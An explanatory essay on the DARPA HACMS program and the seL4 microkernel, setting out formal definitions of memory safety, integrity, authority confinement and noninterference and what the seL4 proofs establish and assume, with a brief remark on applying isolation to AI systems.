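# Isolation, integrity and noninterference as specifications: from the HACMS vehicles to AI systems

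## The HACMS program and the words this subject needs

In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee over a cellular network while a *Wired* reporter was driving it on a highway. They adjusted the air conditioning, radio and windshield wipers, then disabled the transmission, so the driver lost control of the car's speed and it slowed to a crawl. Fiat Chrysler, the manufacturer, recalled 1.4 million vehicles days after the magazine's story appeared. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) uses this attack to explain the problem that HACMS set out to solve. HACMS, short for High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems, was a research program that the three managed at DARPA, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. It rebuilt the software of drones, a helicopter and ground vehicles so that remote attackers could not take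 them over.

The *ODI Resume* (2015), the notice with which the US road-safety regulator NHTSA opened a review of the recall, lists no crashes or injuries, only the researchers' demonstration on the Jeep. Fiat Chrysler's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017), puts the number of vehicles at 1,416,903. The company wrote there that it had not determined that a defect existed, and that exploiting the flaw had required physical access to a vehicle and a long period of writing code. Miller and Valasek wrote that the attack worked on vehicles anywhere in the United States without anyone touching them. Both accounts of the access needed can be true, because the pair studied one Jeep for a long time and what they learned then applied to all the others. HACMS concentrated on remote attacks because someone with physical access can sabotage only one car at a time.

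The car's layout made matters worse. Valasek and Miller (2015), in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, found that the radio was connected to both of the Jeep's internal networks. One carried messages for things like the heater and the seats, the other for the brakes, the power steering and the transmission. After breaking into the radio, the researchers needed a further stage before they could send messages on those networks, but nothing in the architecture kept the steering apart from the radio. Software in the radio could reach the transmission but had no need to, a flaw one can identify without any opinion on how to drive a Jeep.

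### The program, its vehicles and its people

HACMS was almost three years old by then. *SMACCM*, the project page of Trustworthy Systems, the Australian research group that supplied the operating-system layer, lists an official kickoff in August 2012 and a final demonstration in April 2017. Academic researchers had given warnings before the program began. In 2010 Tadayoshi Kohno and Stefan Savage showed that someone who plugged into a car's diagnostic port could replace the software on every computer in the car. In 2011 they did the same in four ways that didn't require touching the car. One used a digital song that played normally on a PC but let the attackers run their own code when the car's CD player read it. DARPA had also given Miller and Valasek grants for earlier work on car security. Fisher and colleagues judged that the Jeep attack showed nothing fundamentally new.

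The program ran in three 18-month phases. More than 100 people took part, according to AFCEA's *DARPA Unveils Hack-Proof Drone, Bomb Bot*. Researchers worked on pairs of vehicles, each made up of an open research platform that everyone on the program could take apart and write about, and a military or proprietary vehicle that only people with the right organizational ties could access. Researchers developed a technique on the open vehicle, and engineers who knew the restricted one then applied it there. The aircraft team's open vehicle was a small commercial quadcopter, which the team renamed the SMACCMCopter. Its restricted vehicle was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot-long helicopter that can fly itself or carry up to two pilots. The ground team had a small Army robot and a heavy equipment-hauling truck fitted with an autonomous driving kit.

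The air team had five organizations and a budget of 18 million dollars. The avionics company Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota built tools for analyzing a vehicle's overall design. Galois, a software firm, made programming languages for writing flight code without the usual memory errors. Trustworthy Systems provided the operating systems. Boeing supplied the helicopter, and its engineers rebuilt most of the helicopter's software. The research laboratory HRL led the larger ground team, which included MIT, Princeton, Carnegie Mellon, the Army's vehicle research center and some members of the air team.

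DARPA also hired a "Red Team" of professional penetration testers, from the firms Draper and AIS according to Aviation Today (2016), to attack the vehicles before any rebuilding and again after each phase. The testers had the source code and design documents. They broke into every original vehicle but failed to break into the rebuilt aircraft.

In the first phase, the air team rewrote most of the quadcopter's software. In the second, it gave the quadcopter two computers, to match the helicopter: a flight computer that keeps the craft in the air and a mission computer that communicates with the ground and runs extras such as a camera. The team deliberately put unverified camera software on the mission computer, because few real systems will ever consist entirely of verified code. The third phase added, among other things, a geofence, a software monitor that overrides other commands to keep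 a vehicle inside a set area. Also in that phase, the program began to try its tools on other military systems. DARPA's case study, *HACMS*, lists satellites and self-driving convoy trucks among the later uses.

### Specification and proof

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. A compiler translates human-written source code into machine instructions, and its specification fits in a sentence: the translated program must behave as the source program does. But Fisher and colleagues say that nobody can write down concisely what it means for the core of an operating system to be correct. A concise specification of flying well is also hard to imagine.

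A proof about software is a mathematical argument that a program meets its specification, and a computer usually checks every step. Testing covers only some inputs, while a proof covers every input the specification allows. Engineers at Amazon Web Services said this matters because their systems pass through too many states for testing to come close to covering them all, and a one-in-a-million event happens there every second. These techniques are called formal methods. They range from automatic checks that take little effort and establish weak properties of millions of lines of code to full proofs of correctness, which took years of expert work for programs of some thousands of lines.

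A proof holds only where its assumptions hold, and it may establish less than one needs. CompCert, a C compiler that its author proved correct, is the standard illustration of the first limit. The computer scientist John Regehr and his colleagues tested a range of C compilers with randomly generated programs and reported 325 bugs, some of them in CompCert. The CompCert bugs were in a part of the compiler that the proof did not cover and in the hardware model that the proof relied on. The team found none in the part that the proof covered, after about six years of computing time. The second limit matters more for what follows. Heiser (2020), in *The seL4 Microkernel*, is careful to call his kernel bug-free "with respect to its specification."

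### Microkernel, partition, capability, policy

Every general-purpose computer has a kernel, the software that runs with full hardware privilege. All other programs have to ask it for memory, files or network access. If an attacker gets to run code inside the kernel, nothing on the machine can stop that code. The Linux kernel has some 20 million lines of code, and Heiser estimates that they contain tens of thousands of bugs. A microkernel contains only the small part of an operating system that must have full privilege. Everything else, such as file storage, network code and device drivers, runs as ordinary programs. seL4, the microkernel that HACMS used, has about 10,000 lines, few enough that its developers could prove it correct. Heiser, who leads work on seL4 and so has a stake in the result, cites a study by his own group which found that a microkernel design would have eliminated 29%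 of known critical Linux compromises and made another 55% less than critical.

A microkernel mainly provides separation. A partition is a compartment of a computer whose programs can reach other partitions only through channels that were deliberately set up. In the second phase of HACMS, the quadcopter's mission computer had two partitions, one for the security-critical code, including everything that communicated with the ground station, and one for a complete copy of Linux with the camera application. This arrangement was meant to keep the quadcopter flying however buggy or hostile the code in the Linux partition was.

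The seL4 kernel uses capabilities to decide what each program may do. A capability is an unforgeable token, kept by the kernel, that identifies an object and the rights its holder has over it. The object might be a stretch of memory, a running task, or a mailbox through which programs exchange messages. A program cannot even refer to an object without a capability to it. One program can stop another only if it holds a capability to the other's task. To send a message, a program needs a capability to the mailbox that includes the right to send, and the recipient needs one that includes the right to receive.

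A running system the size of the quadcopter's has tens of thousands of these objects and tokens, too many for anyone to review. So engineers reason about a coarser description called a policy, a graph with a box for each partition and an arrow for each permission to write to, read from or send to another partition. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick, Kuz and colleagues, 2018) works through a simplified policy for the mission computer. The camera software and the WiFi link are in the Linux box, and the radio to the ground station has its own box. Both boxes connect to a small cryptography component, and only that component connects to the driver for the cable to the flight computer. If an attacker takes over the Linux box and tries to send the flight computer a forged order, the order must pass through the cryptography component, which forwards nothing without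 valid authentication. The attack therefore fails if that component works and the kernel enforces the policy.

### What a vehicle should do, and what a program may not do

HACMS had two kinds of vehicle requirements. One kind describes what the vehicle should do. For example, *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) gives a requirement from the air team's list that if the radio link between air and ground fails, the aircraft must switch to the behavior specified for that case. Someone who knows aircraft has to write this requirement, because they must decide what counts as a failed link and whether an aircraft that has lost contact should land, hover or fly home.

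Other requirements limit what one program on the vehicle may do to another. One that Klein and colleagues name for the mission computer is that untrusted payload software, such as the camera's, cannot influence how the vehicle flies. Proving this means showing that the camera's partition cannot change the parts that control flight, except through the narrow channel that the policy allows. The proof does not require a definition of good flying. With different nouns, the same requirement fits a car, where the radio must not influence the transmission, or an insulin pump, where the display must not influence the dose. A property is domain-independent if one can state it in this way, without mentioning what the system is for.

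The independence is only partial, because writing the policy requires knowledge of the aircraft. Somebody had to know which code keeps it in the air, put that code in a box away from the camera, and decide which messages the boxes need to exchange. But the theorem about the kernel is the same for any suitable policy, so a group of operating-system researchers in Sydney could prove it without knowing anything about helicopters.

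Some requirements fall in between. Cofer and colleagues required that the aircraft execute only well-formed commands from the ground station. This requirement is partly about aircraft, since it mentions commands and a ground station, but it doesn't distinguish good commands from bad ones. The team deliberately left that out and assumed that an authorized user may give any order, including one that crashes the aircraft, because they thought it would be a mistake to limit in advance what a legitimate user of a military drone might choose to do.

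Apart from a few items such as the geofence, HACMS proved little about how its vehicles should move. It left that to the operator and to flight tests, in which the helicopter's safety pilot noticed no difference in handling. The vehicles still withstood their attackers. People feared a crash or a stolen helicopter, yet requirements restricting what programs may do to each other were enough. The reasons must lie partly in the properties, partly in the vehicles, and partly in who the attackers were.

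Proving these properties may tell us less about harm to people when the program in the partition is an AI system that writes messages, runs code or moves someone's money. An engineer can still prove that the system changes only the files the policy allows and contacts only the addresses on a list. A camera driver does not need to affect the flight, so isolating it removes nothing useful. But an AI assistant that sends email is meant to affect the people who read it, and a harmful message may go out through a channel the policy deliberately allows.

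## What memory safety, integrity and noninterference say

### One computer that behaves like several

The idea of partitions is older than seL4. Around 1980, most security kernels that enforced a policy imposed a single rule on the whole machine, typically the military rule that information may move up to higher classifications but never down. Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, used a printer to show that such a rule suits ordinary work badly. The program that queues print jobs must read everybody's files, so it runs at the highest classification. It then cannot delete a lower-classified file after printing it, because deleting counts as writing to a lower level. Designers exempted such programs from the rule, and it was then no longer clear what a proof of the whole system's security would have to show.

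Rushby proposed starting from an imaginary system in which each component has its own computer in its own box, with a few cables between the boxes. Two boxes with no cable between them plainly cannot communicate. The kernel's only job is to reproduce this arrangement inside one machine, so that the shared machine is indistinguishable to each component from separate ones. He called this a separation kernel. Its design does not depend on what the components are for. The British defence laboratory at Malvern had already built one for a PDP-11/34 minicomputer that took up about 5,000 words of memory. It gave each component a fixed region of memory, passed on interrupts, and switched to the next component when the running one yielded the processor.

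Rushby also turned "cannot tell" into something one can prove, under the name *Proof of Separability* (1982). Suppose the machine hosts a red and a black component. Let RED(X) be the part of the machine's state X that makes up red's imaginary private computer, and BLACK(X) the same for black. When the machine performs an operation for red and moves from X to Y, two things must hold:

RED(Y) = the state red's private computer would have reached by itself

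BLACK(Y) = BLACK(X)

Four further conditions cover devices and the choice of the next operation. Together they establish complete isolation, which is too strict for most systems because their components usually need some channels between them. For such systems, Rushby suggested "cutting" each permitted channel by giving its two ends separate copies of the object they share, then proving that the components are now isolated. That proof would show there was no other channel. He later reported a subtle flaw in this indirect argument, although the method for complete isolation had survived scrutiny. No one stated exactly what a system with some permitted channels must satisfy until the 1990s, and that statement is the last in this line of definitions.

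### Memory safety

Separation matters inside a single program too. Memory safety usually means that a program touches only the memory it was given, within bounds and while it is still valid. In *The Meaning of Memory Safety*, Azevedo de Amorim, Hriţcu and Pierce (2017) instead define it by what a programmer may conclude about a piece of code without studying it closely. They consider a list of forbidden errors a poor definition because programmers disagree about which pointer tricks in C are errors, and because the danger lies less in an error than in its consequences, which in C depend on accidents such as where the compiler placed the data.

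The model is a small programming language. A pointer in it is a pair (i, n), where i identifies a block of memory and n is a position within the block. Every new block gets a fresh identifier and is filled with zeros. Arithmetic on a pointer can change n but never i, so a program cannot make up a pointer to a block it was never given, and the identifier works like one of seL4's capabilities. Any access outside a block or to a freed block stops the program with an error.

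Write ⟦c⟧(s) for the outcome of running code c from state s. The central theorem, which they checked by machine along with the others, is that adding memory makes no difference:

if ⟦c⟧(s₁) = s₁′, then ⟦c⟧(s₁ ∪ s₂) = s₁′ ∪ s₂

Here s₁ must define all the variables that c uses, the blocks of s₁ and s₂ must not overlap, and the equality holds up to a renaming of block identifiers. If the code finishes when it has only s₁, it finishes with the same result when s₂ is present, and s₂ is unchanged. Companion theorems cover code that runs forever and code that stops with an error. The error case needs the stricter condition that s₁ contains no pointer into s₂, not even a stale one, because the extra memory could otherwise turn a failed access into a successful one.

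Noninterference, roughly the requirement that one part of a system makes no difference to what another part observes, now follows. Suppose s₂ and t₂ are two different extra memories, neither reachable from s₁. On s₁ alone, the code finishes, fails or runs forever. By the theorems, that outcome carries over to both s₁ ∪ s₂ and s₁ ∪ t₂, so the two larger runs must agree. The code does not change the unreachable memory, and its outcome does not depend on what that memory contains or whether it exists.

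If an image decoder in a web browser is written in a memory-safe language and has no pointer to the stored passwords, it can neither alter them nor read them directly. Establishing this requires checking which pointers the decoder holds, but not whether it decodes images correctly. The Heartbleed attack on the encryption library OpenSSL worked because C offers no such guarantee. Code that handled an innocuous array read past its end and returned sensitive data from unrelated parts of the program.

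Many real languages provide only part of this guarantee because they let a program convert a pointer to a number, which may depend on how much memory the rest of the program has used. The decoder might then guess which website the user is visiting. Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues proved that the secrecy half of the result fails in such a language, but the integrity half still holds, so code cannot change memory it cannot reach.

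### Integrity and authority confinement

That surviving half is integrity, and between partitions the kernel has to enforce it. The plainest formal version is one of the conditions in Rushby (1992), *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*. Let dom(a) be the partition that performs action a, step(s, a) the state that follows when a happens in state s, and alter(u) the set of locations that partition u may change. Then for every state s, action a and location n:

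if contents(step(s, a), n) ≠ contents(s, n), then n ∈ alter(dom(a))

If an action changes a location, whoever performed the action had the right to change it. The condition doesn't require anything to change, so a kernel that ignored every request would satisfy it.

The statement is longer for a real kernel, because a kernel contains more than numbered locations. In *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, Sewell, Winwood and colleagues define a relation, integrity p s s′, between the state s before a kernel call and the state s′ after it. Here p contains the policy graph, the assignment of every object to a box in that graph, and the box on whose behalf the kernel is acting. The relation holds if each object, each piece of user memory and each entry in the kernel's record of which capability came from which has changed in an acceptable way. Eight rules determine which changes to objects are acceptable.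 One accepts any change to an object in the acting box, and another accepts an object that has not changed. A third, for messages, allows the registers of a thread in another box to change, whatever the message contains, if the thread was waiting at a mailbox and the policy has a Send arrow from the acting box to that mailbox.

This makes integrity an upper bound on writes. It is also transitive, meaning that if it holds from s₀ to s₁ and from s₁ to s₂, it holds from s₀ to s₂, so a result about single kernel calls extends to a long series of them. Sewell and colleagues valued it chiefly because it limits the effects of code that is impractical to verify. Given the policy, one can determine, without reading the Linux source, what a partition containing millions of lines of Linux cannot change.

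There is a gap in this, though. Programs on seL4 can copy capabilities and pass them to each other, so rights move around while the system runs. If a partition could pick up a right that the graph does not show, a bound based on the graph would be worthless. Authority confinement closes the gap. Let rights(s) be all the authority that exists in state s, expressed as arrows between boxes. Leaving out side conditions, for every kernel call that takes s to s′:

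if rights(s) ⊆ p, then rights(s′) ⊆ p

The graph starts as an upper bound on every program's rights and remains one. Programs may pass rights to one another freely within that bound.

Authority confinement fails for some graphs, and Sewell and colleagues list the conditions a graph must meet. The acting partition must not have full control over another box, and no box may be able to send capabilities to another unless the policy already gives each full control over the other. Their running example is a device that connects one terminal to either of two networks of different secrecy. To switch networks, a small manager program shuts down the old router, an untrusted copy of Linux, and starts a fresh one. The theorems cover the router but not the manager, because the manager needs control over the router to do its job. A general property can cover components with little power, but the code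 of trusted components like the manager must be verified separately.

### Noninterference

Integrity does not limit what a partition may learn. Many early systems added a matching rule for reads, but Rushby pointed out in 1981 that such rules protect the places where information is stored, not the information itself. In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer instead asked whether one group's actions affect what another group observes.

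Rushby's 1992 report gives their definition in a convenient form. A machine has a set of states, a starting state s₀, a set of actions, and two functions: step(s, a), as before, and output(s, a), the result that whoever performs a gets back in state s. Write run(s, α) for the state after a whole sequence of actions α. The policy is a relation between partitions, where u ⇝ v means that u may influence v. Every partition may influence itself. Now define purge(α, v) as the sequence α with every action deleted whose partition may not influence v. The machine is secure for the policy if, for every sequence α and every action a:

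output(run(s₀, α), a) = output(run(s₀, purge(α, dom(a))), a)

Rushby describes this as an experiment in which a partition performs an action and observes the result. The machine is secure if the result can never reveal whether partitions forbidden to influence that partition had acted earlier.

A small example shows what this catches. Suppose partition C runs the camera software, partition F runs the flight software, and the policy forbids either from influencing the other. The kernel keeps a pool of three free message buffers that both partitions share. C has one action, c, which takes a buffer if one is free. F has one action, f, which tries to send a message. If a buffer is free, f takes it and returns "sent". Otherwise it returns "failed".

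Suppose C performs c three times and then F performs f. The pool is empty, so F gets "failed". If we delete C's actions, the pool still holds three buffers and F gets "sent". The outputs differ, so C interferes with F, although C never touched F's memory or sent F a message. If C can also give buffers back, it can encode a message to F by emptying and refilling the pool. A path like this, not intended for communication, is called a covert channel.

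The repair is to split the pool, giving C a quota of two buffers and F a quota of one. C's third request now fails, and F's send succeeds both in the full run and in the purged run, where C's actions are deleted. If F tries a second send while its first buffer is still in use, it gets "failed" in both runs. The number of buffers left to F depends only on what F has done, so F gets the same results in both runs for every sequence of actions.

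As a result, F can never have more than one message waiting, even when the camera is idle, whereas before it could have had three. The definition also does not protect F's ability to send. A kernel in which F's send always failed would satisfy it, since C's behavior would make no difference to the failure.

Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues run into the same problem in memory safety. Their theorems assume that memory never runs out. On a real machine, one part of a program can use so much memory that another part's request fails, and the failure reveals something about the rest of the program. One remedy they mention is again a quota, this time on how much memory each untrusted component can allocate.

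The number of free buffers in the pool is a stored value that C can alter and F can observe. Rushby proved that access rules guarantee noninterference under certain conditions. One is that whenever u may alter something v may observe, the policy contains u ⇝ v. The shared pool breaks this condition, but an analyst will notice only if the buffer count is listed among the stored values. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula's earlier model of military security had a similar gap. It left out the kernel's own tables, and two of the operations they specified for Multics let information leak.

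### One run or two

Someone with a complete recording of one run can check it for integrity by looking at what changed at each step and who was acting. A single unauthorized write is a violation. One recording is not enough to check noninterference. Suppose it shows C taking three buffers and F's send failing. The leaky shared pool produces this recording, but so does a kernel in which sends always fail, and that kernel satisfies noninterference. To tell the two apart, one has to know what would have happened without C.

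Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, built a general theory on this difference. They model a system as the set of all its possible runs. An ordinary property is a set of acceptable runs, and a system has the property if all its runs are in that set. Access control is one example. A hyperproperty is a set of acceptable systems, so whether one run is acceptable may depend on which other runs the system has. Noninterference and all the other information-flow policies they examined have to be stated as hyperproperties. So does a requirement on average response time over all runs, which has nothing to do with secrecy.

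Some hyperproperties are not much harder to prove than ordinary properties. If two finite runs are always enough to expose a violation, one can run two copies of the system side by side and prove an ordinary property of the pair. Clarkson and Schneider showed that this reduction works for any fixed number of copies. Observational determinism, a close relative of noninterference that requires a system to look deterministic to users without access to secrets, needs two copies.

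There is a less obvious consequence for proofs about code. One usually proves a property of a simple model and then shows that the code refines the model, meaning that every behavior of the code is also a behavior of the model:

execution(code, s, α) ⊆ execution(model, s, α), for every starting state s and sequence α

When code refines a model, anything true of every run of the model is also true of every run of the code, so integrity carries over. Noninterference may not carry over. Clarkson and Schneider's example is a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, with the choice left unspecified. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so the system satisfies noninterference. A program that always outputs the secret bit refines this system but reveals the secret.

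Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *Noninterference for Operating System Kernels*, avoid this problem by requiring that the model leave open no choice whose result any partition could observe. Refinement preserves this stricter form of noninterference, but the researchers had to specify more precisely some parts of seL4's model that earlier proofs could leave vague.

### Unwinding

Noninterference is defined over all sequences of actions, of any length, so it can't be checked one sequence at a time. Goguen and Meseguer's solution, which they called unwinding, uses conditions on single steps that together imply noninterference. Whoever writes the proof first decides, for each partition u, when two states s and t look the same to u, written s ~ᵤ t. Rushby's version then requires three conditions to hold.

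- Output consistency: if s and t look the same to the partition performing a, then output(s, a) = output(t, a).
- Local respect: if dom(a) may not influence u, then s ~ᵤ step(s, a).
- Step consistency: if s ~ᵤ t, then step(s, a) ~ᵤ step(t, a).

These conditions are enough, by induction on the length of the action sequence. The full run and the purged run both start from s₀. If an action survives the purge, both runs perform it, and by step consistency their states still look the same to u. If the purge deletes it, only the full run performs it, and by local respect u sees no difference. The final states therefore look the same to u, so by output consistency u's next action gives the same result in both. The argument does not depend on what the actions do.

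In the buffer example with quotas, let two states look the same to F if F has the same number of buffers left in both. F's send depends only on that number and changes only that number, and C's requests don't change it, so all three conditions hold. With the shared pool, no choice of views meets all three. If F's view includes the number of free buffers, C's requests change it and local respect fails. If F's view leaves the number out, a full pool and an empty pool look the same to F, but F's send gives different results in the two states, so output consistency fails. Rushby proved that every secure system has a choice of views that meets the conditions.

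Local respect resembles integrity because it concerns one step of one run. It is the old separation-kernel condition BLACK(Y) = BLACK(X) in new notation. Step consistency still compares two states, but only for one step. Murray and colleagues kept this division for kernels, with an integrity condition that one can prove in the ordinary way and a confidentiality condition that requires comparing two states. They had to change Rushby's assumption that each action belongs to a fixed partition, because a kernel that receives a request has to look up which program is running. The partition therefore depends on the state, and the proof must also show that the partitions cannot affect the scheduler's choice of which one runs next.

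The theorem proved about seL4's code uses a variant of noninterference called nonleakage. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues explain in *seL4* that deleting other partitions' turns makes little sense on a fixed timetable, because every partition can work out how many turns the others have had. Nonleakage instead compares two starting states that agree on the scheduler's data and on the contents of every partition that the policy allows to send information to partition p, directly or through others, over the next n steps. After those steps, the contents of p must be the same in both. In the buffer example, this compares a camera program that is about to take three buffers with one that will take none.

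All of these definitions cover only what the model contains. The seL4 model has no fine-grained clock, so if C's activity slows F's operations, F may notice a delay that the model leaves out.

### Flows through an intermediary

Complete separation is rarely what a vehicle needs. In the simplified HACMS mission computer, let R be the ground radio, K the cryptography component and L the driver for the flight computer's cable. The policy allows R ⇝ K and K ⇝ L but not R ⇝ L, so the relation is intransitive.

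The purge definition gives the wrong answer here. If the ground station orders a turn, the definition requires us to delete everything R did, because the policy does not include R ⇝ L. The order then never reaches L, so L's observations differ from those in the original run. The system therefore counts as insecure, although the order took the route the policy prescribes. Adding R ⇝ L would be no better, because it would permit a connection that skips the cryptography. Rushby made the argument with an encryption device whose "red" side must pass message bodies to the "black" side only through the cipher, and headers only through a bypass.

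J. Thomas Haigh and William Young proposed the repair in the 1980s, which is to delete an action only if nothing that happened later could have carried its effect along permitted arrows. Rushby made this exact with a function sources(α, u), the set of partitions whose influence could reach u by way of the sequence α. It works backwards from the end:

sources(empty sequence, u) = {u}

sources(a followed by α, u) = sources(α, u), plus dom(a) if dom(a) ⇝ v for some v in sources(α, u)

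The new purge, ipurge, keeps an action if its partition is in sources at that point and deletes it otherwise. Security is defined as before, with ipurge in place of purge.

In this example, the radio R performs an action r, the cryptography component K performs an action k, and L is the observer. We start with the set {L} and work backwards through each sequence. In the sequence r, k, K may influence L, so K joins the set and k stays. R may influence K, so R joins too and r stays. In the sequence k, r, the radio acts last. R may not influence L directly, and no later action can pass on its effects, so we remove r. L may therefore observe effects of the radio's action only if the cryptography component acted after it.

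Unwinding still works with a weaker form of step consistency, in which step(s, a) ~ᵤ step(t, a) has to hold only if s and t look the same both to u and to the partition performing a. What u observes may now depend on what the acting partition can observe, which lets K pass information on. When the policy is transitive, the new definition of security is equivalent to the old one. Rushby also proved that transitive policies are exactly the military kind, where everyone has a clearance and information only moves upward.

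Noninterference was hard to formalize for policies that let information flow only through an intermediary. Goguen and Meseguer's first treatment of these policies was incorrect, as they recognized in a second paper. Rushby argued that Haigh and Young had the right definition but an unwinding theorem that was either false or of little use, and he checked the proof of his own theorem by computer. The definition is still not settled. Van der Meyden's *Architectural Refinement and Notions of Intransitive Noninterference* (2012) works with several competing definitions, and he has argued elsewhere that those based on ipurge are too weak for some policies. Rushby's unwinding conditions are strong enough to guarantee some of the stricter alternatives, so proofs that rest on them may establish more than intended.

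### What an engineer has to supply

Goguen and Meseguer separated the description of a system from the policy that sets its security requirements, and Purdue University's lecture slides *Noninterference* start their account with this distinction. None of the formulas above has a term for flying or any other purpose, so for a given kernel only the policy changes from one system to the next. Memory safety needs no graph, because the pointers that a piece of code holds serve as one.

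An engineer who uses seL4 does not have to draw a separate graph for the noninterference policy, because Murray and colleagues compute it from the access policy. One partition may influence another if the access policy lets the first affect anything the second can find out about. The scheduler may influence every partition, but no partition may influence the scheduler.

These properties are therefore only as strict as the policy. If the graph has an arrow from every box to every other, purge deletes nothing, and any machine satisfies noninterference. If the camera software and the flight software share a box, neither is protected from the other, because integrity allows any change a box makes to itself. In both cases the theorem would still hold, but the aircraft would be much less safe.

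The policy also leaves open what an intermediary does with the information it receives. Once the cryptography component has acted, ipurge keeps the radio's earlier action, and the definition neither limits how much of the message gets through nor requires the component to check it. Rushby noted in 1992 that specifying the cipher and the bypass is a separate problem. The red side of his 1981 encryption device might use the bypass to send message text unencrypted, so he put a censor in the bypass that lets through only traffic with the form of legitimate protocol exchanges. The censor reduces the leak to an acceptable rate but doesn't stop it, and whoever writes its rules has to know what a legitimate header looks like.

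## What the seL4 proofs establish and what they assume

Noninterference for a kernel with three message buffers and a quota can be proved in a few sentences, but seL4 has thousands of lines of C, and its parts are so interdependent that a mistake in one can break a guarantee about the others. The Sydney group that wrote seL4 proved its properties in stages, starting in 2009 with functional correctness, which means that the code does exactly what its detailed specification says. Integrity and authority confinement followed in 2011, then noninterference and a check of the compiled program in 2013. All the later results rest on functional correctness. The researchers wrote almost all of these proofs in Isabelle/HOL, a program in which people construct proofs and a small core checks every step.

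### From a specification to the C code

*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes the kernel at three levels. The abstract specification specifies what every kernel call does but not how. The executable specification, which a tool translated from a Haskell prototype, contains all the data structures and algorithms. The third level is the C code. The team proved that the C code refines the executable specification and that the executable specification refines the abstract one. The abstract specification therefore allows every behavior of the C code.

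To prove refinement, one defines which lower-level states correspond to which upper-level states, then shows that every kernel call preserves this correspondence. The proof usually requires invariants, which are facts that hold before and after every call. The seL4 team proved more than 150 of them, which took about 80% of the effort on the first refinement.

One group of invariants concerns the reuse of memory. Before a program can put new objects in a region of memory, the kernel must be sure that no capabilities to old objects there remain. It checks only whether the capability for that region has any descendants in the kernel's record of which capability was derived from which, so it doesn't have to search the whole machine. This check is enough because the invariants guarantee that every object in use has a capability pointing to it, and that every capability to an object in the region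 descends from the capability for the region. If that capability has no descendants, nothing in the region is in use.

If its assumptions hold, the proof guarantees that the kernel never crashes, never follows an invalid pointer, finishes every call, and cannot be subverted by malformed arguments. These guarantees go well beyond memory safety. Student projects and a port to x86 processors had uncovered 16 defects in the C code before the main verification effort, which uncovered another 144. In one case, the Arm interrupt controller returned 0xFF to signal that no interrupt was active, but one place in the kernel checked for zero.

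Klein and colleagues concede that a cynic could say the refinement proof shows only that the code has no more bugs than its specification. The abstract specification is almost 5,000 lines long, and nobody can tell by reading it that one partition is safe from another. The security theorems address this problem. The team could prove them about the abstract specification alone because refinement extends them to the code.

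### Integrity and the conditions on the policy

Integrity carries over to the C code exactly for the memory of ordinary programs, but only in a looser sense for the kernel's own data. The abstract specification records which capability came from which in a tree, whereas the C code uses a linked list. When a program moves its own capabilities, the kernel may have to update pointers in neighboring list entries that belong to another program. Sewell and colleagues therefore stated integrity for the tree, where such a move changes only the program's own part.

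To use the theorem, an engineer must supply a policy and show that the running system fits it. Brecknell (2022), in *Explaining the seL4 integrity theorems*, works through an example with a client and a server. The engineer draws a box around each program and its private memory, and a separate box around each thing the programs share: a page of memory, a mailbox for requests, and a signal the server uses to notify the client.

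Next, the engineer shows that every right present in the system appears as an arrow in the graph. Some rights are easy to miss. For example, a thread that has started sending a message and is still waiting counts as having the right to send, because the kernel does not check its capability again when the message goes through.

The graph must also be well formed. Besides the limits on controlling other boxes and passing capabilities, this requires the acting box to have every right over itself. The acting box must also be allowed to send to any box that receives interrupts, which are signals from devices that need servicing. This is because an interrupt may arrive while any program is running, and the theorem treats the resulting message as sent by that program.

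If these conditions hold, then whatever code the client runs, it can change the shared page and wake a server thread waiting at the mailbox, but it cannot change the server's private memory. Sewell and colleagues wrote that integrity gives a guarantee about a component "without the need to consult the code of the component."

The bounds are coarse because the theorem treats most kinds of authority as complete control. In a system with a trusted program, such as the router manager, the theorem limits what the untrusted programs can change before the manager runs. Someone then has to work out what the manager does from its own code. After the manager has run, the theorem applies again, perhaps with a new policy.

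The team found no behavior that violated integrity during the proof, and changed no code for it. An earlier proof had exposed a few access-control flaws in the specification, such as "read-only" capabilities to threads, which made little sense.

### Confidentiality against programs that collude

Murray and colleagues proved their variant of noninterference for the 8,830 lines of C that made up the kernel in 2013. Under their threat model, the machine has a single processor and working hardware, and is physically secure. After startup, all code outside the kernel is malicious and works together to break the policy. The attackers know the configuration and code of the whole system, including the kernel, but not the contents of the other partitions. They can run any instructions and attempt any kernel call.

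The integrity theorem supplied part of the proof, since it implies that nothing in partition p changes if the running partition may not influence p. Most of the work went into the other case, where information may flow to p and the team had to show that no other information flows with it. Sending a notification to another partition was among the hardest calls to verify, because the kernel checks the state of the receiving mailbox, for example whether anything is waiting there. The team had to prove that the sender observes the same result whatever that state is.

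Several features of the kernel were incompatible with the theorem. The original scheduler chose threads by priority, so whether one partition ran could depend on what another was doing. The team replaced it with a scheduler that gives each partition a fixed-length time slice in a fixed rotation and uses priorities only within a partition. If a partition has nothing to do, the processor idles until the slice ends.

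The researchers handled the remaining problems by restricting the system's configuration. The kernel does not isolate one partition's interrupts from another's, so only the timer may interrupt, and device drivers must poll their devices. When partitions exchange ordinary messages, the sender waits for the receiver, so the receiver can signal back. A strictly one-way channel therefore has to use notifications or shared memory.

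Deleting a capability in seL4 may leak information between partitions, which surprised even people who had worked on the kernel for years. The kernel destroys an object when the last capability to it is deleted, so a program that deletes its own capability may be able to find out whether another partition still holds one. The remedy is to put a spare copy of every capability that crosses a partition boundary into a container that no partition can access, so that no partition can delete the last copy. As a result, nobody can remove a communication channel between partitions while the system runs.

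These restrictions suit a device whose tasks are known in advance, but they work badly on a general-purpose computer because its users start programs at will and want the whole processor when nothing else is running.

### Checking the compiled program

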